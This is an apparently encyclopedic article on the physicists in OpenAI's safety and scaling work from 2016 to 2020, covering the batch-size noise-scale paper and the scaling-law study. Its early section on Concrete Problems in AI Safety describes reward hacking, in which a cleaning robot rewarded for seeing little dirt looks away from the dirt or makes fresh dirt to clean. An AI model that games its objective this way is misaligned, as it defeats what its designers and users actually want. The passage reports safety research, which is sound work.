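# Physicists in OpenAI's safety and scaling research, 2016–2020

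## OpenAI's safety team and how physicists joined it

Between 2016 and 2020, a small group of researchers at OpenAI, an artificial intelligence laboratory in San Francisco, measured how neural networks improve as they get larger and are trained on more data. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, and training adjusts them. The group found that the improvement follows simple formulas, now called scaling laws, and this work helped inspire GPT-3, the large language model that OpenAI released in 2020. The group had grown out of OpenAI's safety team, and several of its leading members had come from physics: Dario Amodei, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Tom Henighan. Here, "physicist" means anyone whose doctorate or main scientific training was in physics, including biophysics. Some of them left at the end of 2020 to found the AI company Anthropic.

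### A two-person safety team

Elon Musk, Sam Altman and several others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a nonprofit. Open Philanthropy (2017) summarised its mission as building safe AI and spreading the benefits as widely and evenly as possible. In *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, Amodei told Wiblin (2017) that OpenAI had about 55 staff in July 2017. Its researchers concentrated on reinforcement learning, in which a program acts in an environment, often a game, and learns from the rewards that follow. Language models were not yet the main business. One project, Universe, connected learning programs to thousands of browser games. Amodei worked on it because he thought it could be used to test safety. Researchers could train a program on one racing game, move it to another, and watch how it went wrong. The connection proved too awkward for machine learning, and by mid-2017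 OpenAI was giving the project less weight.

Amodei began graduate school at Princeton in theoretical physics. After his father died of a rare illness in 2006, he turned to biology, according to Big Technology's *The Making of Dario Amodei* (2025), and joined a laboratory that studied the retina, where he helped invent a better sensor for recording its signals. His doctorate was still in physics. He told Wiblin that he had applied models from statistical physics to the brain, then used techniques from physics and electronics to make the measurements needed to test them. He went on to study proteins in and around tumours as a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, and in November 2014 he moved to the Chinese search company Baidu to work on speech recognition. He told Big Technology that he noticed "very smooth trends" there as his team made its models bigger, several years before anyone at OpenAI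 wrote down a scaling law.

Nothing suggests that Amodei's employers wanted him for his physics. The Baidu team took him for a biologist and hesitated to hire him until an engineer, Greg Diamos, read the code he had written at Stanford and urged them to do so. Amodei later considered joining OpenAI at its founding, but he was unsure about it and spent ten months at Google Brain, Google's neural network research group. He joined OpenAI in July 2016. OpenAI's announcement mentioned his speech-recognition system, a paper on AI safety and his time at Google Brain, but not his physics.

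*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) supplied the new team with its first agenda. The paper appeared in June 2016, while Amodei was still at Google, and set out five research problems about accidents, meaning unintended harmful behaviour that results from poor design. Two of the problems arise when designers give a system the wrong objective. A robot carrying an object across a room may knock things over because nobody thought to penalise it for that (the problem of side effects). A cleaning robot rewarded for seeing few dirty surfaces may learn to look away from the dirt, or to make fresh dirt and clean it up (reward hacking). A third problem, scalable supervision, arises when the right objective is impractical to check often. People can only rarely tell the robot whether they like the state of the room, so it has to learn from stand-ins that are easier to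 check, such as visible dirt. The last two problems concern learning itself. The system should explore without doing anything catastrophic, such as walking off a ledge, and it should cope, or at least fail gracefully, when conditions differ from those it trained on. Most of these examples come from *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016), OpenAI's post welcoming the paper. Google Brain led the work, with co-authors from OpenAI, Berkeley and Stanford.

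Safety was an awkward subject in the field in 2016. Conn (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety with Dario Amodei and Seth Baum*, had watched four White House symposia on AI that summer and was struck by how often researchers insisted on discussing only short-term issues. Anthropic later published a conversation among its co-founders in which Amodei recalled that people usually talked about AI safety abstractly, and that he and Chris Olah, a colleague at Google Brain, had wanted to ground it in the machine learning of the day. Another co-founder, who had sounded out about 20 Google Brain researchers to build support for the paper *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, now thinks it did not pick quite the right problems and values it more for building consensus.

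A year after Amodei arrived, the safety team consisted of him and Paul Christiano, who had co-authored the paper and wrote a blog on AI alignment. A third researcher was due to join in a few weeks. By November 2017 Amodei was Team Lead for Safety Research, and TWIML AI's *AI Robustness and Safety with Dario Amodei* (2017) listed the team's two areas as robustness and alignment. Roughly, robustness means a system keeps behaving acceptably in unfamiliar conditions, and alignment means it does what people want.

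The team's best-known early result was in alignment. Christiano, Amodei and an OpenAI colleague, Tom Brown, worked with researchers at DeepMind, Google's other AI laboratory, to train programs from human preferences instead of a hand-written score. The method, as Amodei explained it to Wiblin, has three parts. A person compares examples of the program's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model learns from these choices to predict the person's preferences. The program then trains by reinforcement learning to behave in ways that the second model predicts the person will prefer, and the person compares examples of its new behaviour. On some Atari games, which take around 10 million time steps to learn, a person had to give feedback only a few thousand times. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip after a person had given feedback for about half an hour. Researchers later named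 this approach reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

None of the five problems in the 2016 paper concerned how performance depends on a model's size. The team's work on scaling came later. One of the founders in the Anthropic conversation said that this work took place within the safety team Amodei had started because its members thought forecasting AI trends would help people take the team, and safety, seriously.

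### The vocabulary of scaling, with one small model

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what comes next by giving a probability to every possible token. In Kaplan's example, from Y Combinator's *Scaling and the Road to Human-Level AI* (2025), a speaker at a journal club remarks that the audience probably expects him to say certain things. After "certain", the word "things" is likely and "elephant" is very unlikely. A small language model might, for instance, give them probabilities of 0.5 and one in a million.

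The loss is the number that training tries to lower. For a language model it is the cross-entropy, which anyone can work out by hand for a single token: take the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, and compute minus its natural logarithm. If the next word is "things", the result is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. If it is "elephant", the result is 13.8. Averaging over a long text of T tokens gives the loss:

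L = −(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T]

where p₁ is the probability that the model gave to the first token, and so on. A model that had learned nothing, and spread its bets evenly over a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, would have a loss of ln 50,000, about 10.8. A loss of zero would take perfect foresight, and since real text is never fully predictable no model gets there.

The small model might have ten million parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network, and train on one billion tokens of text. The number of parameters, N, is the model's size. At each training step, the computer takes a batch of text, measures the loss on it, and calculates the gradient, the direction in which changing the parameters would increase the loss fastest. For this model, the gradient is a list of ten million numbers, one for each parameter. The computer then shifts every parameter slightly against the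 gradient to reduce the loss, and takes the next batch. With a batch size of 50,000 tokens, one pass through the billion tokens takes 20,000 steps.

Using batches of 100,000 tokens instead of 50,000 would halve the number of steps, and training might finish sooner because several machines can split a batch. The speedup depends on how noisy the gradient is. The gradient from one batch is only an estimate, since a different 50,000 tokens would have given a somewhat different direction. Larger batches average away some of this noise, but more averaging hardly helps once the estimate is good. Beyond a point that researchers call the critical batch size, larger batches mostly waste computing. The gradient noise scale, which is the variance of the gradient across examples divided by the gradient's squared size, roughly predicts the critical batch size.

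Compute, written C, is the total number of arithmetic operations in the training run. A common rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, so the small model needs 6 × 10⁷ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10¹⁶ operations. The usual unit is the PF-day. One PF-day is the work that a machine doing 10¹⁵ operations a second does in a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The small model uses about 0.0007 PF-days, which is one minute of work for that machine.

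Next comes the relation at the centre of the whole subject. Suppose that the small model ends its training with a loss of 4.0, and that researchers then train larger and larger versions with as much text as they can use. In a power law, the loss varies as a fixed power of the size. With an exponent of −0.1, picked here because it gives round numbers, the formula is L = 4.0 × (N / 10 million)^(−0.1), and the results look like this:

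| Parameters | Loss | Log₁₀ of parameters | Log₁₀ of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 4.00 | 7 | 0.60 |
| 100 million | 3.18 | 8 | 0.50 |
| 1 billion | 2.52 | 9 | 0.40 |
| 10 billion | 2.00 | 10 | 0.30 |

Every tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by about 21 per cent, whatever the starting size, and halving the loss takes a thousandfold increase. People plot power laws on logarithmic axes because they make a straight line there, as the two right-hand columns show: each time one goes up by 1, the other goes down by 0.1. If the decline were exponential instead, with the loss falling by 21 per cent for each additional 90 million parameters, the loss would also reach 3.18 at 100 million, but it would be down to about 0.3 at a billion. Two formulas can therefore give the same losses for the first two models and very different losses for the third, so telling them apart takes measurements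 over a wide range of sizes.

A scaling law is a formula of this kind, fitted to real training runs, that predicts a model's loss from its size, the amount of data or the compute. Someone who has trained only the three smaller models in the table can extend the straight line to estimate the loss of the fourth before training it.

The same formulas help in deciding how to divide a fixed amount of compute between model size and training text. The 6 × 10¹⁶ operations used to train the small model could also train a model ten times larger on a tenth as much text, with 100 million parameters and 100 million tokens. The compute-optimal split is the one that gives the lowest loss, and researchers have disagreed about what it is.

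RLHF comes after a language model has learned to predict text. People compare pairs of the model's answers, and further training makes the kind of answer they prefer more likely.

### Old friends

Kaplan was an established theoretical physicist before he became involved in AI. According to Wikipedia's *Jared Kaplan*, he finished his doctorate at Harvard in 2009 with the thesis *Aspects of Holography*, held postdoctoral posts at Stanford and the nearby SLAC laboratory, and has been a professor at Johns Hopkins University since 2012. He moved through collider physics, cosmology and string theory, but said in the Y Combinator talk that he became a little frustrated and bored because progress seemed too slow. Friends kept telling him that AI was becoming a big deal. He did not believe them at first, because people had been working on it for 50 years and the methods he remembered from his student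 days had not impressed him.

In the Anthropic conversation, Kaplan said he had done physics for a long time, got bored, and wanted to spend more time with his friends, one of whom was Amodei. Amodei did not remember making an explicit pitch. He said he had shown Kaplan results from AI models to make the point that they applied generally, and that after seeing enough of them Kaplan was persuaded.

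Amodei and Kaplan had known each other for years by then. Olah remembered meeting both on his first visit to the San Francisco Bay Area, at 19, when they were postdocs. Amodei was a postdoc at Stanford, and Kaplan was there too until he left for Johns Hopkins, so their friendship probably dates from 2012 or earlier, before Amodei had worked at any AI laboratory. Both also received fellowships from the Hertz Foundation, which supports doctoral students in the sciences and profiles the two men in *Dario Amodei, PhD* and *Jared Kaplan*.

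Kaplan's accounts of when he started working on AI differ by about a year. He told the other founders he had been a professor for "like six years or so" when he began, which suggests 2018. In June 2025 he said he had been working on AI for about six years, which suggests 2019. The earlier date fits the publications better, because he, McCandlish and Amodei published a paper together in December 2018.

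Kaplan said in the same Anthropic conversation that he thought he had helped to recruit McCandlish. The two had worked in related areas of physics. McCandlish (2012) listed elementary particles, string theory, gravity and "gauge-gravity dualities" among his interests in a profile for a US government fellowship, written as he was about to start his doctorate at Stanford. Physicists also call these dualities holography, which was the topic of Kaplan's thesis. According to The Org's *Sam McCandlish*, he went on to work on quantum gravity at Stanford and then held a postdoctoral fellowship at Boston University.

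Physicists were not the only people OpenAI recruited through acquaintances. A founder who had worked under Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, at the payments company Stripe recalled introducing him to Amodei while Brockman was starting OpenAI. Personal ties also extended to the laboratory's funding. When Open Philanthropy granted OpenAI $30 million over three years in March 2017, its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped oversee safety and governance. The foundation disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. In a circle this small, a physicist whose old friend ran the safety team was well placed to hear about the work, and it is hard to tell how much of the physicists' presence that alone explains.

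### The Fellows programme

The other way in was a program of paid six-month apprenticeships, which OpenAI began in 2018 for people who wanted to do AI research but had no formal background in it. *OpenAI Fellows Fall 2018* (Schiavo, Mordatch and Schulman, 2018) described the program and invited applications for its second round. Fellows spent the first two months studying a curriculum of key topics, learning about OpenAI's current projects and writing a research proposal. They spent the remaining four months carrying out the proposal, with an OpenAI researcher as mentor. Pay matched that of the more selective software internships in the Bay Area. The round had at most six places, with priority for people who could join OpenAI full-time afterwards. Applicants had to show past projects or serious self-study. Schiavo and colleagues wrote that the cohort then in progress included people from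 genetics, software engineering, physics and theoretical computer science.

McCandlish belonged to that first cohort, which must have started by the end of May 2018. In December, Hall (2018) reported in *OpenAI Fellows Summer 2018* that each of the six had gone from beginner in machine learning to core contributor within six months, and named theoretical physics and bioengineering as fields whose expertise could yield insights for AI. The report was also a recruiting notice, so its praise should be discounted somewhat, but McCandlish's case supports it. OpenAI summarized his final project in one line, saying that the tradeoff between the experience and the training time that a system needs to reach a given score is predictable. This is the central idea of the batch-size paper that he published with Kaplan and Amodei the same month.

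He therefore came by both routes. Kaplan's encouragement led him, a string theorist, to consider applying, and the programme paid him a salary for six months while he learned the field.

OpenAI's notices about its Fellows programme suggest that it was looking beyond physics. When the second cohort finished, OpenAI (2019) named classical music, statistics and mathematics as the fields that had brought insight, and hired all six Fellows. In 2018 a separate scheme, the OpenAI Scholars, took eight people from more than 700 applicants. One of them, Christine Payne, had a physics degree from Princeton, as OpenAI noted, but had gone on to neuroscience and medicine at Stanford.

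Amodei's advice from the year before is consistent with this. He told Wiblin that the safety team mainly lacked very strong machine-learning talent, and that he saw no particular reason for a young student who wanted to work in machine learning to take a doctorate in another field. People who already had a degree in physics, neuroscience or mathematics could switch, and sometimes brought a useful perspective. He had known no machine learning himself until he was 28 or 29. As a test that didn't depend on a person's degree, he recommended finding a model in a recent paper, building it, trying to get it working quickly, and seeing whether the work was enjoyable.

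### The people

Four physicists played leading parts in the scaling work. Henighan is the least documented of them. In *Tom Henighan*, he lists a physics doctorate at Stanford, a job as a machine-learning engineer at Beehive AI, and then work on scaling laws at OpenAI. Wikipedia's *Sam McCandlish* includes the table's papers on batch size and scaling among its selected works.

| Person | Training | Arrival at OpenAI | Role and papers |
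|---|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | Physics doctorate at Princeton, in biophysics | July 2016, from Google Brain | Started the safety team; later a research director who led GPT-2 and GPT-3. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), learning from human preferences (2017), large-batch training (2018), scaling laws (2020) |
| Jared Kaplan | Theoretical physics doctorate at Harvard; professor at Johns Hopkins | About 2018, through his friendship with Amodei | Scaling research and GPT-3. Large-batch training (2018), first author of the scaling-law study (2020) |
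| Sam McCandlish | Theoretical physics doctorate at Stanford | 2018, in the first cohort of Fellows, with Kaplan's help | Scaling research. First author on large-batch training (2018), scaling laws (2020) |
| Tom Henighan | Physics doctorate at Stanford | By early 2020, after Beehive AI | Scaling research. Scaling laws (2020) |

The table leaves out most of the people these four worked with. The 2020 scaling-law study has ten authors, and the other six include Tom Brown, Alec Radford, Scott Gray and Rewon Child. Brown had already worked with Christiano and Amodei on human preferences, and was later first author on the GPT-3 paper. Radford was first author on the papers about GPT and GPT-2, the line of language models that the group was scaling up. Child had developed a variant of the transformer, the type of neural network all these models use, that needs less computation. Gray joined OpenAI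 at about the same time as Amodei, from the chip company Nervana Systems, where he had written very low-level code to make neural networks run fast on graphics processors. OpenAI called his routines for some of the basic operations the fastest available. Training the same network at many different sizes depends heavily on that sort of skill.

Engineers had not always felt welcome in AI safety. One of Anthropic's founders, who had come from startups and admitted to not being great at maths, remembered asking in 2016 how to help with it. Some people said the work required great skill in decision theory. OpenAI said engineering skill was enough, which convinced the founder.

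The group came together gradually, around projects. In the Anthropic conversation, the founders said that GPT-2 came first, then the scaling laws, then GPT-3, with the same people drifting towards whatever was working. The physicists had begun collaborating slightly earlier. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei wrote the December 2018 paper with the OpenAI team that was training a program to play the video game Dota 2, which used enormous batches. They studied how large a batch could get before it stopped being worth the extra computing.

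## Predicting how large a training batch can usefully be

In 2018, researchers were training image classifiers on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with batches of up to 64,000 images. OpenAI's Dota 2 program learned from batches of more than a million timesteps, each a moment of play, while a few thousand were enough for simple Atari games. Little theory existed to explain these differences or predict how large a batch would be useful for a new task.

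The limit caps the number of machines that can share the work. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes a system in which up to 1,536 graphics processors each handled 1,920 timesteps per training step, for a total of up to 2.9 million. If the useful limit had been 10,000 timesteps, six processors would have been enough.

Researchers usually found the limit by trial and error. Large batches often work only with a carefully tuned learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step, so someone who skipped the tuning might wrongly conclude that large batches did not work. For years, people trained ImageNet and Atari models with much smaller batches than they could have used.

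In *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018), McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei proposed predicting the largest useful batch size from the gradient noise scale, which researchers can measure during a single training run. McCandlish did the work as an OpenAI Fellow, Christiano supplied initial ideas, and the Dota team measured the noise scale for its own program. Statisticians use similar measures to choose sample sizes, and others had already suggested this one for neural networks. The paper added a simple formula linking it to training speed and a systematic set of measurements.

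### How noise limits the useful batch

Let θ be the list of the model's parameters and L(θ) its loss, averaged over all the data. The true gradient G is the gradient of L(θ), and g is the noisy estimate of G from a batch of B examples. Over many batches, g averages out to G. The covariance of g is Σ/B, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the gradients from single examples, so doubling the batch size halves the variance. The diagonal of Σ holds the variance of each component of the single-example gradients, and the other entries show how the components vary together.

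A training step moves the parameters from θ to θ − εg, where ε is the learning rate. For a short step, a quadratic formula approximates the new loss:

L(θ − εg) ≈ L(θ) − ε Gᵀg + ½ε² gᵀHg

Gᵀg is the two lists multiplied entry by entry and summed. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, which describes how the loss curves. The middle term is the reduction in loss from moving downhill, and the last is the increase from overshooting as the loss curves back up.

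Averaged over all possible batches, Gᵀg becomes |G|², the squared length of the true gradient. The last term picks up an extra piece from the noise:

expected loss ≈ L(θ) − ε|G|² + ½ε² [GᵀHG + tr(HΣ)/B]

Here tr, the trace, means the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Noise adds to the cost of a long step and nothing to the gain, so a noisier gradient calls for a shorter step. Setting the derivative with respect to ε to zero gives the best learning rate:

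ε = ε₀ / (1 + 𝓑/B), where ε₀ = |G|² / (GᵀHG) and 𝓑 = tr(HΣ) / (GᵀHG)

ε₀ is the best learning rate for someone who knows the true gradient exactly, and 𝓑 is the gradient noise scale. With the best learning rate, the expected fall in the loss shrinks by the same factor, 1/(1 + 𝓑/B). If the noise scale is 1,000, a batch of 100 makes 9 per cent of the progress of a perfect step, and a batch of 200 makes 17 per cent, nearly twice as much. A batch of 1,000 makes half. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 only raises the figure from 91 to 95 per cent.

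The Hessian is expensive to compute. If the loss curved equally in every direction, H would be a multiple of the identity matrix and would cancel, leaving the simplified noise scale, which is the gradient's variance divided by its squared length:

tr(Σ) / |G|²

McCandlish and colleagues called the assumption of equal curvature unrealistic, but they used the simplified version for most of their measurements because it takes almost no extra computation. When several machines share a batch, each computes a gradient from its own portion before they average the results. The squared length of a batch's gradient is, on average, |G|² + tr(Σ)/B, so measuring it before and after averaging gives two equations that can be solved for |G|² and tr(Σ). If the average squared length is 11 for portions of 100 examples and 2 for the full batch of 1,000, then |G|² is 1 and tr(Σ) is 1,000, and their ratio gives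 a noise scale of 1,000.

### Trading steps for examples

A batch of size B needs 1 + 𝓑/B steps to match one perfect step, and those steps use B + 𝓑 examples. Adding this up over a whole run gives a relation between S, the number of steps needed to reach some level of performance, and E, the number of examples processed on the way:

(S/Smin − 1) × (E/Emin − 1) = 1

With very large batches, training approaches Smin, the smallest possible number of steps. With very small batches, it approaches Emin, the smallest possible number of examples. McCandlish and colleagues defined the critical batch size as Emin/Smin. Their theory predicts that this ratio roughly equals the noise scale, suitably averaged over the run.

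Suppose that a task has an Smin of 10,000 steps and an Emin of 10 million examples. Its critical batch size is then 1,000, and the formula gives these results:

| Batch size | Steps | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 50,000 | 12.5 million |
| 1,000 | 20,000 | 20 million |
| 4,000 | 12,500 | 50 million |
| 16,000 | 10,625 | 170 million |

The number of steps roughly determines how long training takes, and the number of examples roughly determines what it costs. Raising the batch size from 250 to 1,000 cuts the steps by 60 per cent and adds 60 per cent to the examples. Raising it from 4,000 to 16,000 cuts the steps by only 15 per cent and more than triples the examples. At the critical batch size, training takes exactly twice the minimum number of steps and twice the minimum number of examples.

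### Eight tasks

To test the prediction, McCandlish and colleagues measured the critical batch size and the noise scale separately on eight tasks. To find the critical batch size, they trained each model at a wide range of batch sizes, searched for the best constant learning rate at each one, and recorded the steps and examples needed to reach a series of targets. The targets for a classifier of house numbers in street photographs (the SVHN dataset) were error rates from 20 per cent down to 0.4 per cent. They then fitted the trade-off formula to the results. They needed only one well-tuned run to measure the noise scale.

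The trade-off formula fitted most tasks very well, though results deviated somewhat from it at very small batch sizes in a few Atari games. The table compares the critical batch size with the simplified noise scale, both averaged over training. Its autoencoders are networks that learn to compress and reconstruct images.

| Task (unit) | Critical batch size | Simplified noise scale |
|---|---|---|
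| MNIST handwritten digits (images) | 200 | 900 |
| SVHN house numbers (images) | 500 | 4,000 |
| CIFAR-10 small photographs (images) | 900 | 2,000 |
| ImageNet (images) | 15,000 | 30,000 |
| SVHN autoencoder (images) | 40 | 2 |
| SVHN variational autoencoder (images) | 200 | 10 |
| Billion Word language model (tokens) | 100,000 | 150,000 |
| Atari, seven games (frames) | 400–8,000 | 1,000–20,000 |
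| Dota, one against one (frames) | 3,000,000 | 300,000 |
| Dota, five against five (frames) | over 8,000,000 (estimate) | 24,000,000 |

The noise scale clearly separates tasks that can use batches of hundreds from tasks that can use millions, but it is a rough guide for any single task. It was eight times too high for the house-number classifier and 20 times too low for both autoencoders, and McCandlish and colleagues had no explanation for the pattern. The test was weakest for the full game of Dota, which had been the most puzzling case. Measuring its critical batch size would have taken too much computing, so McCandlish and colleagues used the Dota team's batch size as a lower bound.

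They explained the puzzle by proposing that the parameter changes suggested by single moments of Dota vary more than those suggested by single photographs. The full game has ten heroes on a large map, and its situations vary widely. They also expected long games and rare rewards to add noise, because it is hard to tell which action earned a reward. The low noise scale of Pong, the easiest of the Atari games, fits this account, but they did not test the causes separately.

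The noise scale also rose during training, typically by a factor of ten or more. For the language model, the critical batch size was about 700 tokens early on and averaged 100,000 over the run. One reason is that the gradient shrinks as the loss falls, while its variance stays about the same. In *How AI training scales* (2018), OpenAI's post accompanying the paper, the three authors gave a more intuitive reason. An image classifier first learns edges and textures, which it can pick up from a handful of pictures. Only later does it learn to tell cats from dogs, and at that stage it can learn something new from many more pictures.

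Larger models had larger noise scales, but apparently only because they reached a lower loss. McCandlish and colleagues trained language models of three sizes and found that all three had about the same noise scale at equal loss. The group later built this dependence on loss into its language-model scaling laws.

### Assumptions and temperature

McCandlish and colleagues wrote that their derivation contained "many unfounded assumptions" and listed six caveats. The derivation looks only one step ahead, and the best next step is not always best for the whole run. When the loss curves much more steeply in some directions than in others, the parameters tend to swing back and forth along the steep ones. The simplified noise scale ignores these differences in curvature. The formulas assume the best possible learning rate, which nobody finds exactly. The quadratic approximation leaves out higher-order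 terms, though the researchers expected this to matter less because each step is small. The theory covers only the training loss, so it cannot rule out that large batches lead to worse results on new data.

In one of their experiments, real training departed far from the one-step picture. They searched for the best length of each step and found that training tended to settle into steps about twice that long, whatever the learning rate. In the quadratic approximation, a step of twice the best length makes no progress. So the theory is poor at predicting how much progress a step makes, though it predicts the relative speed of different batch sizes well. The support for it therefore comes more from the results on the eight tasks than from the derivation.

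The measured noise scale also depends on the learning rate, which makes prediction harder. McCandlish and colleagues dealt with this in an appendix, using an idea from statistical physics. They treated the loss as potential energy and the parameters as a particle in a valley, which the randomness of the batches jostles as heat would. The hotter the particle, the higher it climbs up the valley's walls. For small batches and plain gradient descent, the temperature T is proportional to ε/B, so it rises with the learning rate ε and falls with the batch size B.

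A higher temperature gives a smaller noise scale because the gradient is larger relative to its variance higher up the valley walls. McCandlish and colleagues found that the noise scale was proportional to 1/T in a toy model, a single quadratic valley that each training example shifts at random. They then tested this on the house-number classifier and the language model. For a short stretch of training, they cut the temperature to one-sixteenth by changing the learning rate, the batch size or both. Each time, the noise scale rose about 16-fold and returned to roughly its old value when they restored the settings.

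This made the method more practical. Well-tuned runs should have the same temperature at any batch size, so a small-batch run that uses little compute can show how large a batch would be useful. A learning rate that is too low will inflate the measurement. In *OpenGNS*, Aach, Wang and colleagues (2026) confirmed both points in modern networks. Their well-tuned runs followed nearly the same noise-scale curve even when batch sizes differed 16-fold. Changing only the learning rate could shift the measurement almost tenfold.

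The noise scale can be derived without temperature, using only calculus and basic statistics, and the analogy doesn't determine which temperature to train at. The physics is also only approximate, because the toy model assumes that training has settled into a kind of equilibrium. According to *Can Stationary Distributions of Scale-Invariant Neural Networks Be Described by the Thermodynamics of an Ideal Gas?* (2025), Chaudhari and Soatto showed in 2018 that the training loss acts as potential energy only if the gradient noise is equal in all directions. McCandlish and colleagues themselves noted that some components can be much noisier than others. Later work has also defined temperature differently. In *SGD as Free Energy Minimization* (2025), it emerges from the balance that training strikes between a low loss and the spread of the parameters, rather than being set in advance by the learning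 rate and batch size.

### The Google study and the "Science of AI"

A month before the OpenAI paper, Shallue, Lee and colleagues at Google Brain published a much larger set of experiments on the same question, *Measuring the Effects of Data Parallelism on Neural Network Training* (2018). They trained 168,160 models on 35 combinations of model, dataset and training algorithm, tuning the learning rate and related settings separately for each batch size. In every case, increasing the batch size at first reduced the number of training steps proportionally, then by less and less, and finally not at all. They found no evidence that large batches must hurt performance on new data, and traced much of the earlier disagreement on this to differences in tuning and computing budgets. These findings partly answered the last of the six caveats.

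Shallue and colleagues did not offer a statistic to predict the limit, and some of their results fit poorly with the noise scale. Training with momentum, which carries part of each step over into the next, could use much larger batches than plain gradient descent, yet the formula for the noise scale has no term for momentum. The dataset tended to matter less than the model and the algorithm, whereas OpenAI's explanation relied heavily on how varied the data are. However, none of the Google team's seven datasets resembled Dota. In a footnote to their post, McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei wrote that the noise scale appeared to explain a major portion of the variation that the Google team had found.

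In the post, OpenAI presented the results as evidence that training neural networks need not be "a mysterious art". After a closing argument about safety, it invited people who wanted to study the "Science of AI" and make training "more data-driven" to apply for jobs, without specifying physics or any other discipline.

### Later tests on language models

The trade-off formula has held up fairly well. In *Power Lines* (2025), Bergsma, Dey and colleagues fitted it to language models of several sizes and found a decent match, except at very small batches. The formula implies that a batch of one example is the most data-efficient, but in practice the loss gets worse below a certain batch size. *How to Allocate Your Tokens?* (2026) therefore proposes a scaling law with three terms, which allows for both a critical batch size and a best batch size greater than one. *When Do Larger Batches Help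 Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) applies the 2018 definition to the reinforcement learning of language models, where training at the critical batch size again takes twice the minimum number of steps.

Researchers disagree about what determines the critical batch size. In *How Does Critical Batch Size Scale in Pre-training?* (2024), Zhang, Morwani and colleagues defined it more strictly, as the batch size at which training needs 20 per cent more data than it would under perfect scaling. They trained models of 85 million to 1.2 billion parameters and varied model size and data separately. By their fit, a model ten times larger trained on the same data has a critical batch size only about 22 per cent larger. Bergsma and colleagues found that the critical batch size grows with roughly the square root of the amount of data, so ten times the data about triples it. They concluded that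 it is determined by the amount of data, and that it appears to depend on loss only because training a model of fixed size on more data also lowers the loss. On this view, a larger model that reaches the same loss with less data should have a smaller critical batch size. Aach and colleagues, however, found that models of different sizes had roughly the same critical batch size at equal loss, as the 2018 theory predicts. Bergsma and colleagues ran the better test of this question, because they also varied the amount of data widely, whereas Aach and colleagues trained each language model on the same 20 billion tokens.

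The noise scale has done worse as a predictor for language models. In *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025) objected that its derivation assumes plain gradient descent, while most language models are trained with Adam, which adjusts the step for each parameter separately. They measured the largest useful batch size directly on OLMo, a family of open models, at 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. From a saved point in training, they trained copies of the model with different batch sizes on 2 billion more tokens each. They took the limit to be the largest batch size whose loss was no worse than with smaller ones, within a small tolerance. During training, this limit rose quickly from near zero and then levelled off at around 17 million tokens. The noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude, and in the larger model it didn't follow the same trend.

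Aach and colleagues found a much smaller gap. Across 433 training runs, the noise scale was too low for language models and image generators and too high for image classifiers, the same split as between autoencoders and classifiers in 2018. They suggested that Merrill and colleagues had measured something closer to the largest batch that training can tolerate, a looser standard than the 2018 definition, which may account for part of the difference. The noise scale was still off in both studies, so it is not a precise tool.

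In *Adaptive Batch Sizes Using Non-Euclidean Gradient Noise Scales* (2026), Naganuma, Gupta and colleagues tried to repair the formula by deriving versions for other training methods. One such method uses only the sign of each gradient component and moves every parameter by the same amount, so noise matters only if it is large enough to flip the sign. To calculate the noise scale for this method, they add up the standard deviations of the components, divide by the sum of the components' absolute sizes, and square the result. When they used the new formulas to adjust the batch size during training, a language model of 160 million parameters reached the same loss in up to 66 per cent fewer steps.

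Because the largest useful batch grows during training, practitioners now normally increase the batch size as training proceeds. In 2018 McCandlish and colleagues raised the batch size along with the noise scale on the house-number classifier. Their theory predicted a gain of only about 4 per cent, and they saw somewhat more. Merrill and colleagues doubled the batch size twice while training a 1-billion-parameter model. They used 43 per cent fewer steps than a run that kept the small batch throughout, and reached a slightly lower final loss. The small-batch run did slightly better on a set of question-answering tests.

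OpenAI used the noise scale when it trained GPT-3, but developers now tend to treat it as a rule of thumb. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) calls the simplified version a useful intuition and "not an exact critical-batch estimator". According to *LIBRA* (2026), Meta raised the batch size for Llama 3 from 4 million to 16 million tokens in two steps, and the Chinese company MiniMax raised it from 16 million to 128 million for MiniMax-01. Both companies tuned the schedule by hand.

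## The 2020 scaling-law study

In January 2020 the group that had worked on the gradient noise scale published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish et al., 2020). They trained language models over a two-million-fold range of sizes and fitted formulas that predict the loss from model size, data and compute. These results bear on how good a finished model will be and whether a larger one would be worth the cost. Researchers can't predict either from the gradient noise scale, which helps them decide how to train a model quickly.

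According to a statement on the paper's first page, Kaplan and McCandlish, both theoretical physicists, led the research. Henighan contributed the experiments on LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Brown, Child, Gray and Radford developed the optimised transformer code, and Radford, Jeffrey Wu and Benjamin Chess developed the text datasets. Amodei gave guidance throughout. The study depended on fast code and a large body of text, and none of the four physicists is credited with either.

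### Models, data and training

The text came from WebText2, an extended version of the dataset behind GPT-2. It consisted of web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and included a page only if its link had earned at least three points of "karma", Reddit's measure of approval. This served as a simple sign that people had found the page interesting or useful. WebText2 held 20.3 million documents, or about 23 billion tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. Kaplan and colleagues set aside 660 million tokens for measuring the loss, and also measured it on books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a broad scrape of the web.

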